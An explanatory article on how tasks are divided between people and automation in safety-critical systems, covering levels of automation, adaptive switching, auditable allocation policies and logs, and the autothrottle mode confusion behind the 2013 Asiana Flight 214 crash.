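# Inspectable and Adjustable Task Allocation between People and Automation in Safety-Critical Systems

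## How work is divided between people and automation, and how the division can be written down

Task allocation is the division of a job's tasks between people and automation at a given moment. Researchers usually call it function allocation. During an airliner's climb, the pilots may steer while a computer manages the altitude. In a nuclear power station, an automatic system may shut down the reactor while the operators isolate a leaking steam generator. Task allocation matters most in safety-critical systems, where a mistake can injure or kill people.

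Many such systems change the division of work while they run, so they need a rule, called the allocation policy, that sets who does which task under which conditions and who may change the arrangement. An allocation is inspectable if the operator can read the current division, and the rule behind it, while the system runs. It is adjustable if an authorised person can change the division or the rule during operation. It is auditable if records allow someone else to establish afterwards who held which task, when that changed and why. A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, a flight recorder can store every switch between pilot and autopilot without showing the pilot any of them.

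### Fixed allocation and the operator out of the loop

At first, designers divided tasks between people and automation once, before the system went into service. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three ways of doing so. Comparison allocation gives each task to whichever party performs it better. Its best-known tool is a list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951. The strengths it gives for people include improvisation, judgement and inductive reasoning, and those for machines include speed, precise force and tireless repetition. Leftover allocation automates everything that engineers know how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. Economic allocation automates a task only where the machine costs less than the person. Under all three methods, the party that receives a task keeps it at all times.

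A fixed allocation cannot adjust when conditions change. A person who outperforms the machine at the start of a shift may not do so ten hours later, or with thirty seconds left to act. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner's lateral navigation (where the aircraft heads) and vertical navigation (how it climbs and descends). Pilots usually handle both at takeoff, often give the vertical part to automation in the climb, hand over both in cruise and take one or the other back for the descent. A fixed allocation allows only four designs, none of them practical: the pilots always do both, the computer always does both, or the computer always does only the lateral or only the vertical part.

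A second reason for moving away from fixed allocation is the effect of automation on the remaining operator. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the classic approach of automating the normal work and leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. This approach leaves people the hardest moments of a job but removes the routine work that would have kept them prepared. Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator who has only been watching performs worse when taking over than one who has been doing the task all along. Manual skill may fade, attention drifts, and the operator loses track of what the system is doing. *Automation*, a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, therefore requires designers to give users an active role at every level of automation, on the grounds that people cannot stay aware of a system by passively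 watching it.

The evidence for the separate parts of the out-of-the-loop problem is uneven. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, found little experimental proof that automation erodes skill, partly because a proper test would need one group of operators to give up the automation for a long period while another kept using it. They also cite studies in which automated driving improved drivers' awareness of their surroundings. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive and the automation frees some of their capacity. Being out of the loop is probably best seen as a serious hazard of supervision whose size depends on how people use the attention that automation frees.

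Designers have tried two remedies. One is to automate less. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, describe a shift from either-or allocation towards intermediate levels that keep the operator involved. The other is to move tasks between people and automation during operation. Inagaki traces this idea to a US Air Force project on cockpit automation, begun at the University of Illinois in 1974, where investigators noticed that pilot and computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting actions. William Rouse, who worked on adaptive aids for pilots, later recalled that frustration with Fitts-style lists led the team to ask why a task should belong to only one performer.

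Changing the allocation during operation has since become the accepted approach. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...*, reviewed 123 sources for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Of these, 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop, and all of them favoured changing the allocation during operation over fixing it. This agreement should be discounted somewhat, because about 39% of the 123 sources offered purely qualitative frameworks and the review left out research on driving. Switching can also disrupt performance. In one experiment that Inagaki reports, a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and performance suffered when the cycles were too short.

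### Ten levels and four stages

The standard vocabulary for partial automation comes from a study of underwater robots, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). People steered these robots from a distance, but the robots did some of the work themselves. Sheridan and Verplank described this division with a scale of ten named levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table follows Sheridan's simplified version from 1992. Its right-hand column applies the scale to an invented case in which someone must close a valve to isolate a leak in a coolant pipe.

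| Level | What the computer does | With a leaking pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator finds the leak, picks a valve and closes it |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen lists every valve that could isolate the leak |
| 3 | Narrows the list | The screen lists the best three |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The screen recommends valve 12 |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Valve 12 closes once the operator presses "accept" |
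| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Valve 12 closes after 20 seconds unless the operator presses "stop" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Valve 12 closes and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Valve 12 closes; the operator must ask to find out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | Valve 12 closes; a program determines whether a message appears |
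| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Valve 12 closes, and the operator has no say |

Real systems are at different levels of this scale. TCAS, the collision-warning system on airliners, tells the pilots to climb or descend but cannot move the controls, so Inagaki puts it at level 4. A ground-collision system for combat aircraft is at level 6 because it warns the pilot to pull up and takes the controls if the pilot does not respond.

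A single number hides a good deal, because a machine can do much of the looking and none of the deciding. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages and gave each stage its own level. Inagaki supplies examples:

- Information acquisition is the gathering and filtering of data. On some aircraft the fire bell stays silent during takeoff until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, even if the sensors have found a fire.
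- Information analysis turns data into a prediction or a summary. A cockpit map draws an arc at the point where the aircraft will begin its descent.
- Decision selection picks a course of action. TCAS does this when it tells the pilots to climb.
- Action implementation carries out the choice. A photocopier that sorts and staples has more of this stage automated than one that only copies.

A committee of the US National Research Council used the four stages to recommend different levels of automation for different parts of air traffic control. It favoured high levels for gathering and analysing information, and wanted human controllers to keep nearly all the decisions.

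Sheridan's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the original levels were a reply to the popular belief that a system was either automated or not, and that Sheridan and Verplank never meant them as design guidance. People have used them that way anyway. Dickerson and colleagues found that the literature overwhelmingly recommends levels 5 and 6, though this doesn't show whether a level predicts how well operators perform. Descriptions of the levels also differ. Dickerson and colleagues describe level 6 as the machine acting, informing the operator and leaving a period in which to intervene, whereas in Sheridan's version that period comes before the action. The difference may hardly matter for a valve, which the operator can open again, but it is critical for a missile launch, which can't be undone.

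### Who changes the allocation, and what sets off the change

When the allocation of tasks can change, automation is called adaptable if the person changes the allocation, for instance by pressing a button, and adaptive if the machine changes it in response to something it measures. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Inagaki counts a system as adaptive if it has criteria for reallocating tasks, whoever applies them, and Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, describes pilot and system as sharing control over the changes. The narrower definitions, which Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) also give in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, are more useful for working out who did what, because they distinguish changes made by the person from changes made by the machine.

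A trigger is the event or measurement that starts a change. Feigh and colleagues sort triggers by origin: the operator (a request, or a measured state such as high workload), the system, the environment, the task or mission, and time or place. They add that designers have paid much more attention to what switches automation on than to what switches it off, although unexpected autopilot disconnections have contributed to accidents. The most ambitious triggers are measurements of the operator. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human automation interaction research*, treat classifying an operator's functional state as one of the field's current problems.

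Researchers disagree about whether the operator or the automation should have the authority to change the allocation. In human-centred design, the operator must always have final authority. Rouse objected in 1988 that a person with enough spare capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it, so the operator who most needs help is the least able to ask for it. Experiments support both positions. In a 1991 study that Inagaki reports, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to automate a second task. Later studies by some of the same researchers found that machine-initiated changes could work better when workload shifted abruptly, and that tired people were less likely to switch on automation they should have used.

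Inagaki used a mathematical model of an engine failure on the runway to examine whether the pilot or the computer should have the authority to abandon or continue the takeoff. Below a critical speed, called V1, the pilot should abandon the takeoff; from V1 onwards, the pilot should continue. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it and act. By comparing the expected losses from wrong and late decisions, Inagaki showed that the pilot should have authority well below V1, and that the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances. A written policy therefore has to cover cases where the authority to decide depends on the state of the system.

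Machine-initiated changes carry a particular risk of mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about which operating state the system is in or how that state works. For example, if the automation takes over under one condition but does something else under a slightly different one, an operator who mistakes one condition for the other will expect the wrong behaviour.

### Sharing a task and trading it

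Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished two ways a person and a computer can work together. They share control when both work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. Inagaki divides sharing into three kinds. The computer may extend what a person can do, as power steering does. It may relieve the person of part of the effort, as when a lane-keeping system adds a gentle torque to the steering wheel. Or the two may partition the task, as when the driver steers while the computer holds the speed.

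Control can be both shared and traded in one vehicle. De Winter and colleagues describe a driver who feels lane-keeping torque through the wheel while adaptive cruise control manages the distance to the car ahead, so steering is shared and speed is traded. They exclude some highly unstable military aircraft from shared control because the computer makes rapid corrections that no pilot could make alone.

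Trading and partitioning make it relatively easy to establish later who held a task, because each task, or each part of a task, has one holder at any moment.

### An allocation policy as a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine is always in exactly one of a limited number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. It suits traded control well. Each state is a mode that assigns every task to either the person or the automation. Each permitted transition specifies the mode it leaves, the mode it enters, the trigger, and the party allowed to make the change.

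Let M be the set of modes and K the set of tasks. A function h(m, k) gives the holder of task k in mode m, either "person" or "machine". A set E lists the permitted transitions, each in the form (from, to, trigger, party). The policy consists of h, E and a starting mode.

Take the coolant pipe again, with three tasks and three modes.

| Task | Manual | Consent | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a leak | Person | Machine | Machine |
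| Decide which valve to close | Person | Person | Machine |
| Close the valve | Person | Machine | Machine |

The policy permits these changes and no others:

| From | To | Trigger | Entitled party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Consent | "Assist" button | Operator |
| Consent | Automatic | Pressure below 60 bar | Machine |
| Automatic | Consent | "Resume" button | Operator |
| Consent or Automatic | Manual | "Manual" button | Operator |

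The system is adaptive in one direction only. If the pressure falls sharply, the machine may take over the decision, but it may not hand it back. The operator has to press "Resume", so the decision never returns without the operator noticing. Pressing "Manual" is an override, an action by which a person takes a task back from the automation or cancels what it is doing.

One morning's log reads as follows.

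| Time | From | To | Recorded trigger | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | (start) | Manual | Shift begins | Operator |
| 09:12:30 | Manual | Consent | "Assist" button | Operator |
| 09:40:05 | Consent | Automatic | Pressure 58 bar | Machine |
| 09:47:20 | Automatic | Consent | Pressure 71 bar | Machine |
| 09:55:00 | Consent | Manual | "Manual" button | Operator |

At 09:50 a second leak opened, and for five minutes no valve closed. Whose task was it?

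An investigator can replay the log from the starting mode. For each entry, the investigator checks that the "from" mode matches the mode the system should be in, that E contains the transition for that party, and that the recorded measurement satisfies the trigger. The investigator then moves to the new mode and looks up who holds each task in the first table. The operator held the decision about valves until 09:40:05, the machine held it until 09:47:20, and the operator held it again after that, so the decision missing at 09:50 was the operator's to make.

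The same replay shows that the change at 09:47:20 was illegitimate. No row of the policy allows the machine to leave Automatic. The operator never pressed "Resume" and may well have believed that the machine was still choosing the valves. Someone who looked up only the mode at 09:50 would have blamed the operator, whereas the replay points to a fault in the automation's switching logic. (The replay still has to follow the illegitimate change, because the system really did change mode.)

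Recording both the old and new mode in each log entry can reveal when an entry is missing. If the 09:47:20 entry were missing, the replay would still be in Automatic when the next entry recorded a move out of Consent, and the mismatch would expose the gap. If the log stored only the new mode, the final entry would look like a permitted move from Automatic to Manual, and the gap would go unnoticed. The rule also needs a history. If a supervisor had lowered the threshold from 60 to 55 bar at 08:00, the takeover at 58 bar would also have been illegitimate, and only a dated copy of the policy could reveal this.

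A log of modes does not record what people do with the controls. In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya after the pilot accidentally commanded a go-around, the manoeuvre for breaking off a landing. By Inagaki's account, the pilot knew the autopilot was in go-around mode, did not cancel the mode correctly and tried to push the aircraft down to land. The autopilot treated the push as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger climb command. The mode assigned the flight path to the autopilot alone, although the pilot was also trying to control it. Only a record of both sets of inputs can show that conflict.

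### When the division is a matter of degree

Some systems have no separate modes at all. In blended control, a computer mixes the person's command with its own. A simple version is

command = w × (person's input) + (1 − w) × (machine's input),

where the weight w runs from 0 (the machine alone) to 1 (the person alone) and may change from moment to moment.

Suppose a driver steers 10 degrees to the left while the machine steers 6 degrees to the right. If the driver's input has a weight w of 0.6 and the machine's has the remaining 0.4, the car steers 3.6 degrees left. If w is 0.3, the car steers 1.2 degrees right. The inputs are the same in both cases, so a record of them would not explain the result unless it also included w.

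With a continuous weight w, whether the person held the steering no longer has a yes-or-no answer. An analyst can count the person as in control whenever w exceeded 0.5, but that threshold is the analyst's choice and not part of the system. There is also no longer a short list of permitted transitions, but a designer can set limits instead, for example that w may never fall below 0.2 or change by more than 0.1 per second. An investigator can then check the record against those limits.

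The record has to be much larger because it must include, at every time step, the weight, both inputs, the combined command and the measurements that set the weight. At 50 samples a second, that is 180,000 rows an hour, compared with five for the cooling system's morning. Even this record does not fully separate the person's contribution from the machine's, because the person reacts to what the machine does. In haptic shared control, where driver and motor both apply force to the same steering wheel, there may be no explicit weight to store, so the record has to include the forces. Working out what the driver would have done alone requires a model of the driver.

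There are still good reasons to share control. Abbink and other defenders of sharing argue that a person who keeps their hands on the controls can catch the automation's errors when it suddenly reaches its limits. An earlier review by de Winter and a colleague found that sharing control improved performance only slightly over manual driving. After arguing both sides, de Winter and colleagues concluded that trading control works better in simple environments and sharing works better in moderately complex ones. A designer who chooses sharing for that reason must also keep the more extensive record it requires.

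### Checking a level before anyone uses it

A policy written as a finite-state machine can be tested before it goes into service. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, do this for human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and computers jointly control physical equipment. They define a level of automation as the set of actions available to the machine. A driving aid that can only sound an alert is at one level, and one that can also brake is at another. This definition is more exact than a number on a ten-step scale, and software can reason about it.

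The checking method, reactive synthesis, treats the situation as a game between the automation and everything it does not control, including the driver, the other car and sensor errors. An algorithm finds the states from which the automation can always avoid disaster, whatever the other side does within the model. If the starting state is one of them, the algorithm produces a winning strategy for the automation. If not, the level of automation is too weak for the job as modelled, and the designers must give the machine more actions or use a more detailed model of the person.

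The person is the hard part to model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues started with a simulated driver built in ACT-R, a computer model of human perception, memory and action that runs in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm fed this driver sequences of inputs, observed its responses, and used them to build a much simpler finite-state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions. The researchers then placed the simplified driver behind another car on a single-lane road and required that it never pass that car, since passing would mean a collision.

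The resulting policy has three modes. In Nominal, the car applies the driver's chosen acceleration unchanged. If the time gap to the car ahead, or the time to a collision, drops below a warning threshold, the system enters Advisory and prompts the driver to look again. Below a lower threshold, it enters Intervention and forces the acceleration into a braking range of −3 to −1.

The guarantee is conditional on the driver behaving like the learned machine, which approximates a simulation that itself approximates a human driver. The method includes a loop for improving the driver model whenever a test against the full simulation fails, but the case study did not use it and involved no human drivers. For now, synthesis can establish that a given set of actions would suffice if the assumptions about the driver hold. This can help a designer find out that a level is inadequate before it is used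 on the road.

A proof of this kind does not remove the need for records. Hajnorouzi and colleagues print a short simulation trace that lists the mode, the acceleration the driver chose and the acceleration the car applied. In one row the driver asks for +2 but the car applies −1 because it is in Intervention mode. The two figures should match in plain Nominal mode, but they differ in two of the three rows in that mode. The driver chooses −2 in one and 0 in the other, and the car applies +1 both times, with a note that the controller took no action. There may be a harmless explanation, such as the columns coming from different instants of the control cycle, but the rows have no time stamps, so a reader cannot tell.

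### Why the setting belongs in the record

An investigator can find out who held a task from the design documents if the allocation is fixed, but if it changes during operation, the documents list only the possibilities. A valve operated late or a missed warning could have come from a person failing at the task, a machine failing at it, or a handover that one side never noticed. These causes call for different remedies, so the investigator must know which allocation was in force to choose between them.

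Feigh and colleagues distinguish three things that such an investigation has to establish: assignment (who performs the task), responsibility (who answers for the outcome) and authority (who may change how the work proceeds, including who does it). Different parties can hold each of these, and a level of automation specifies neither responsibility nor authority. An operator may be responsible for a result without having the authority to bring it about, which Feigh and colleagues call a double bind. In the cooling example, the operator had the task at 09:50 because the machine had changed the assignment without the authority to do so. This can be established only because the log records which party made each change.

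The same reasoning applies when nothing has gone wrong, for example when a plant wants to know whether its Consent mode leads to better decisions than Automatic. If the plant does not record which mode produced each result, it can only calculate an average over both. It also needs to record the triggers, because a machine that takes over only when the pressure is falling will handle harder cases than the operator does, and its results may look worse for that reason alone.

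Regulators need the written policy even earlier, when they decide whether to license a system. Dickerson and colleagues report that an evaluation found the US nuclear regulator's guidance adequate for reviewing how adaptive automation monitors a plant and detects failures. The guidance was insufficient for reviewing the possible configurations, the conditions that trigger a change between them, and the operator's changing role.

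## Airliner autopilot modes and the crash of Asiana Flight 214

An airliner has an allocation policy much like the one for the leaking pipe, except that several sets of modes operate at once. On the Boeing 777, roll modes control where the aircraft heads, pitch modes how it climbs and descends, and a third set engine power. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to follow the roll and pitch modes. The flight director calculates the same steering and shows it as bars on each pilot's screen, which a pilot can follow by hand when the autopilot is off. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers.

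Pilots select autopilot modes with buttons on the mode control panel, where they also set a target heading, altitude and speed. They can also leave much of this to a flight computer, or fly by hand. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson simulated four ways of dividing the work of an approach between the pilot and the automation, from highly automated to mostly manual. The model adds monitoring work for the pilot wherever the automation performs a function the pilot is still responsible for.

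The flight mode annunciator, a strip across the top of each pilot's main display, shows active modes in large green letters. Armed modes, which will take over once some condition is met, appear below in smaller white letters. The autothrottle, which has five main modes, has its own section of the strip.

| Annunciation | What the autothrottle does |
|---|---|
| SPD | Adjusts power to keep the target airspeed |
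| THR | Sets the power that the pitch mode needs for a climb or descent |
| THR REF | Sets power to a reference limit |
| IDLE | Moves the levers back to the rear stop |
| HOLD | Cuts the current to its motors, so the levers stay where the pilot leaves them |

Either the autopilot or the autothrottle can control airspeed, depending on the mode. At constant power, an aircraft slows when its nose rises and speeds up when its nose drops, so in some pitch modes the autopilot can keep a target speed through pitch alone. In other pitch modes, the autopilot follows a path and the autothrottle keeps the speed with engine power. The autothrottle controls airspeed only in SPD mode.

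### Changes that pilots command and changes that they don't

The simplest way to change modes is to press a button. When a pilot selects vertical speed (V/S), for instance, the aircraft climbs or descends at the chosen rate. But during a descent, the same press can also switch the autothrottle from HOLD to SPD, although nobody has touched an autothrottle control.

When a pilot arms an autopilot mode, the mode takes effect later. To follow the localizer, a radio beam along the runway's centreline, the pilot presses a button while the aircraft is still some way off the beam. The old roll mode stays active until the aircraft reaches the beam, and the system then switches modes automatically. On Asiana 214, the switch came 41 seconds after the command.

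The system also makes changes that no pilot has requested. Cox's *Automation exceptions and flight path management* describes a 777 feature that pilots call autothrottle wake-up. If the airspeed stays below a minimum for one second, the autothrottle engages and restores the target speed. This is adaptive automation in the strict sense, because a measured speed triggers the change.

A fault can also produce a change. In a 2020 bulletin, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, described 777 autothrottles that had advanced the thrust levers to takeoff power, probably because of a short circuit in the wiring of the takeoff/go-around switches. The aircraft's computers registered a switch press that no one had made. Someone reading a log of that signal alone would wrongly conclude that the pilot had made the change.

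An override is harder to classify. A pilot who pulls the thrust levers against the autothrottle's motors has certainly acted, but may not have intended the mode change that follows. A change of this kind was central to the crash of Asiana 214.

### The approach to San Francisco

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines 777 from Seoul struck the seawall in front of runway 28L at San Francisco International Airport. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reprints long extracts from the NTSB's second-by-second account.

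The pilot flying was an experienced captain in training on the 777, with 33.5 hours in the type. The other pilot, who was in command, was on a first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer observed from a seat behind them. The weather was clear, but the glideslope, the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides for the Board's public meeting, the trainee had never before flown a real 777 on a visual approach without a glideslope.

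Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. The pilot flying had just set the mode control panel to 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. To descend faster, he then selected flight level change (FLCH SPD), a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel while the autopilot controls speed through pitch. He had apparently forgotten the altitude setting. Because the aircraft was below 3,000 feet, the autothrottle began to add power for a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. By design, pulling the levers against the autothrottle's motors put the autothrottle into HOLD.

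| Time | Event | Autothrottle | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:25.7 | Pitch mode changes from V/S to FLCH SPD | SPD to THR | 1,550 | 172 |
| 11:26:28.8 | Pilot disconnects the autopilot | THR | 1,500 | 169 |
| 11:26:33 | Levers reach idle | THR to HOLD | – | – |
| 11:26:38 | Pilot flying's target speed becomes 137 knots | HOLD | 1,300 | 165 |
| 11:27:14.8 | Aircraft passes 500 feet with engines near idle | HOLD | 500 | 137 |
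| 11:27:31.0 | Runway lights show the aircraft far too low | HOLD | 219 | 122 |
| 11:27:39.3 | Low-speed alert sounds | HOLD | 124 | 114 |
| 11:27:44.7 | Autothrottle leaves HOLD after the instructor pushes the levers forward | HOLD to THR | – | – |
| 11:27:46.9 | Airspeed reaches its lowest point | THR | 39 | 103 |
| 11:27:50 | Aircraft hits the seawall | THR | – | 106 |

At 500 feet the aircraft was, by coincidence, almost exactly on the right path at the right speed. But it was sinking at 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path, and its engines were turning at 24% when 56% was appropriate. Asiana's rules called for a go-around at that point. Cox, who investigated the flight's operations for the Board, counted 28 seconds from when the speed fell below 137 knots to when anyone advanced the thrust levers.

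### One annunciation, two divisions of work

The annunciator worked throughout. When the autothrottle went into HOLD, the display changed from THR to HOLD and put a green box around the word for ten seconds. The word then stayed on both pilots' screens for more than a minute, so the allocation was inspectable by the usual test.

The autothrottle had also been in HOLD and the pitch mode in FLCH SPD five minutes earlier, when the controller cleared the flight for the approach at 11:21:49, but the same annunciation meant something different then.

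| | At 11:21:49 | After 11:26:33 |
|---|---|---|
| Autothrottle mode | HOLD | HOLD |
| Pitch mode | FLCH SPD | FLCH SPD |
| Autopilot | On | Off |
| Holder of the airspeed task | Autopilot, through pitch | Pilot flying |

In the notation used for the cooling plant, the display correctly showed the mode, m, but not h(m, airspeed), the holder of the airspeed task. The crew could work that out only by combining the autothrottle mode with the pitch mode and the state of the autopilot. HOLD describes what the autothrottle's motors are doing, but it does not indicate that airspeed is now a human task or that the wake-up feature is unavailable.

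The missing wake-up probably mattered a great deal. With the flaps set for landing, it would have engaged at 124 knots, 8 knots below the reference landing speed of 132. The airplane slowed through 124 knots a little before 11:27:31, so a working wake-up would have engaged about 20 seconds before impact. The Board's tests indicated that a go-around begun as late as 11 seconds before impact would probably have cleared the seawall.

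The way out of HOLD was no easier to see. The Board's report lists five conditions, any of which would have ended the mode:

- The aircraft reaches the altitude on the panel. It was descending away from 3,000 feet.
- A pilot selects a new pitch or autothrottle mode. Neither pilot saw a reason to.
- A pilot switches off the autothrottle's arming switches. Nobody did.
- A pilot pushes the thrust beyond its limit. The levers stayed at idle until the last seconds.
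- The autopilot is off and both flight director switches are off. The autopilot was off, and so was the left-hand flight director, but the right-hand one stayed on.

Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off on a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The 777 manuals did not mention this practice. If both switches had been off at the same time, even briefly, the autothrottle would have switched to SPD mode, again without anyone intending it, and kept the speed at 137 knots.

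### What the crew believed

The pilot flying told investigators he believed that the autothrottle would maintain the selected speed whenever it was on, and that after a manual override it would resume once the pilot let go of the levers. He also expected it to add power automatically at minimum speed, as he believed a similar protection did on the Airbus A320 he had flown before. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), he took the instructor's late remark "it's low" to refer to height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further.

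These beliefs affected where the pilots looked. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports a talk by two of the Board's investigators, Cox and William Bramble. Bramble explained that people check an automated quantity less often as their manual work increases, and that their expectations influence where they look. A crew that thinks the automation is maintaining the airspeed has little reason to keep checking the airspeed. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24 seconds.

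As a safeguard, a pilot usually calls out each selection so that the other can check it against the annunciator. The pilot flying did not call out FLCH, and the instructor was busy with the flaps then. The report, as Lacagnina quotes it, found it unsurprising that everyone missed HOLD, since research shows that pilots often overlook mode changes, especially unexpected ones. Tiredness and the high, fast approach made the change even harder to notice.

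The division of work between the two pilots had also become unclear. On a training flight, the instructor tends to do more and the trainee to defer more. Bramble said each pilot believed the other was responsible for starting a go-around, possibly because the airline's policies were inconsistent about who had the authority. Feigh and colleagues' distinction between holding a task and having the authority to change it applies to two pilots as much as to a pilot and a computer.

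Other people at Asiana shared the misunderstanding. One 777 instructor, asked what would happen if a pilot pulled back the levers in the same situation, said that the autothrottle would stay in SPD and push them forward again. A simulator instructor who had trained Asiana's pilots since 2006 learned only in 2012 that HOLD removed the low-speed protection. In 2010 an FAA test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was alarmed when the autothrottle of a Boeing 787, which uses essentially the same logic, did not stop the speed from falling in HOLD. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the Board, cited that flight in a partial dissent and argued that such misunderstandings were fairly common.

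Investigators questioned only a handful of people after a famous crash, so it's hard to put a number on "fairly common". Two of the instructors answered correctly about HOLD, but the mistakes came from people who taught or tested these systems, so one trainee's inattention can't be the whole explanation.

### What the recorders could establish

Investigators had recordings from three devices. The flight data recorder stored modes, speeds, pitch commands and lever positions. The cockpit voice recorder stored speech and alerts. The quick access recorder, which airlines use for routine downloads, stored the positions of the flight director switches.

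By combining the recorded modes with control inputs, the Board could separate the automation's actions from the pilot's. Just after the change to FLCH SPD, the thrust levers began to move forward and the pitch commands called for a climb. The levers then moved backwards, against the autothrottle's command, and the autothrottle mode changed to HOLD as they reached idle. The modes alone would have shown THR followed by HOLD but not the cause, while the lever positions would have shown a pilot reducing power but not that this had switched off speed control.

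The recordings also corrected the crew's memories. Both pilots said that the instructor had turned off both flight directors before turning one back on, but the quick access recorder showed that the right-hand switch never moved. The pilot flying remembered thinking about FLCH but could not recall whether he had pressed the button. The recorded change of mode showed that he had.

The recorded data could show which word was on the annunciator, but not whether anyone read it or what the crew understood. The voice recording is little help and could mislead. The instructor said "flight director" half a second before the mode changed to HOLD, and the pilot flying answered "check" a second after the change. This might look like an acknowledgement of the new mode, but none of the three pilots remembered seeing it. No recording captured the belief that the autothrottle would wake up, and the Board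 learned of it from interviews. If the pilots had died, investigators could have rebuilt the same table but would have had to guess why nobody touched the levers.

### Reviewing flights that end normally

Airlines also analyse this kind of data from ordinary flights, a practice called flight data monitoring or, at US airlines, flight operational quality assurance. Staff download the recordings, and software searches them for events outside set limits, such as a steep descent close to the ground. Analysts then look for patterns across many flights. International standards require operators of large airliners to have such a programme, but in the United States it is voluntary. Airlines usually withhold the pilots' names from the analysts because the aim is to find hazards, not to discipline anyone.

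Comparison with ordinary flights can show how unusual a crew's behaviour was. The Board noted that about 97% of unstable approaches continue to a landing, so the crew's decision to continue the approach at 500 feet was typical of the industry. To find earlier cases like Asiana 214, an analyst would have to search for flights in which the autothrottle was in HOLD, the autopilot was off and speed was falling below its target, all at the same time. Searching only for flights that exceeded a limit on speed or descent rate would not be enough to identify mode problems.

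Before the crash, an Asiana ground instructor had encountered the behaviour on three approaches and warned students about it, including the pilot who flew the accident approach. The instructor called it an "anomaly", although the system was working as Boeing had designed it. Rosenkrans quotes Cox's complaint that Asiana neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing about it. Data monitoring might have found those three approaches, but it took a person to recognise that the behaviour was surprising, and the airline had no process for getting such observations into its manuals.

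### Where the Board, the airline and Boeing disagreed

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* names four probable causes, all crew errors: mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off speed control, monitoring the airspeed poorly and starting the go-around too late. The first contributing factor it lists is the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, together with their inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. The NTSB concluded that these made mode error more likely.

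Asiana accepted that its pilots had let the speed fall, but it also blamed the aircraft. According to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014), the airline called the warning that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining speed "inadequate" and said the low-speed alert came too late for a recovery. It also objected to logic that disabled the minimum-speed protection. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Asiana believed the autothrottle should keep the proper speed even after a pilot has put it in HOLD.

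Boeing replied that the crew had many visual and tactile cues that the speed was falling and the thrust setting was wrong. The company said every system had performed as designed, in a statement carried by Global News' *Asiana air crash probe focused on pilots' actions, automated controls*. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* reports Boeing's position that HOLD keeps pilots ultimately in charge, a principle its airliners had followed for more than 30 years.

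On older models, Cox explains, a pilot who wanted to adjust the power briefly had to disengage the autothrottle first. HOLD lets the pilot move the levers without the motors pushing back, which avoids the kind of struggle between pilot and autopilot that preceded the Nagoya crash. The drawback is that the pilot takes over a task by touching a lever, possibly without meaning to, and keeps it until one of five conditions is met.

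Boeing was right that the crew could have saved the aircraft by watching the airspeed, and the Board agreed insofar as it named poor monitoring as a probable cause. But the cues Boeing listed show that speed is falling, not whether the pilots or the automation should correct it, and a crew that expects the automation to do so may wait for it to act. Asiana's claim that the pilots' belief was reasonable is weaker, since the flight crew operations manual contained the exception and an instructor had warned this trainee. The Board's position, that nothing had malfunctioned but the design could still confuse pilots about whether the autothrottle was controlling speed, seems the most defensible of the three.

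Accounts of Boeing's manuals also seem to conflict. Sumwalt wrote that after the 2010 test flight Boeing added clearer guidance for the 787 but not for the 777, whereas the simulator instructor mentioned a 2012 update to the 777 manual. Whatever that update contained, Asiana's training slides still left out the exception, and its simulator exercise demonstrated the wake-up feature without showing when it would not work.

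### Changes since the accident

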